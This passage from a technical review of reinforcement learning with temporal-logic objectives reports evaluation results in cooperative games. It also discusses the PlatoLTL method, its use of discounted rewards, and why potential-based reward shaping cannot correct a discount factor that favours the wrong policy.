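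The experiments used five random seeds for training and 1,000 new episodes to evaluate each result. In the stag game, the estimated satisfaction probability was 1.000, with a 95% confidence interval whose lower bound was 0.957. The best agent's estimate was above 0.9 in five other games, 0.817 in a harvesting game and 0.503 in a coin-collecting game. The confidence intervals apply to games of the tested length, and running more episodes of that length would not show whether coordination would last for 1,000 rounds.

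*PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) breaks endless tasks into finite pieces to train agents that can follow many different temporal-logic instructions, including ones they have not seen in training. In one task, a robot arm must move a cube back and forth between two positions forever without carrying it to two others. The paper defines the best policy as the one most likely to satisfy the instruction over an infinite run, but the learning problem uses discounted rewards with γ below 1.

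The agent is trained on finite sequences of subgoals, each with things to reach and things to avoid. During a task, it obtains such a sequence from the automaton's current state, so it always has a next subgoal to pursue. This suits recurrence when the next subgoal always remains reachable. However, a discounted reward for the next subgoal can still favour a faster route that risks permanent failure.

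To help the agent find difficult subgoals, Cloete and colleagues add a reward for getting closer to them. A function Φ measures how close the agent is, and a move from state s to s′ earns an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). In the discounted sum over a whole run, all these terms cancel except −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. This changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

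In the hardest environment, the full method raised success rates from nearly zero to between 75% and 97%, so better guidance and a better representation of the task can help an agent learn a task it previously could not. But the extra reward does not change the ranking of policies, so it cannot correct a discount factor that favours the wrong policy.
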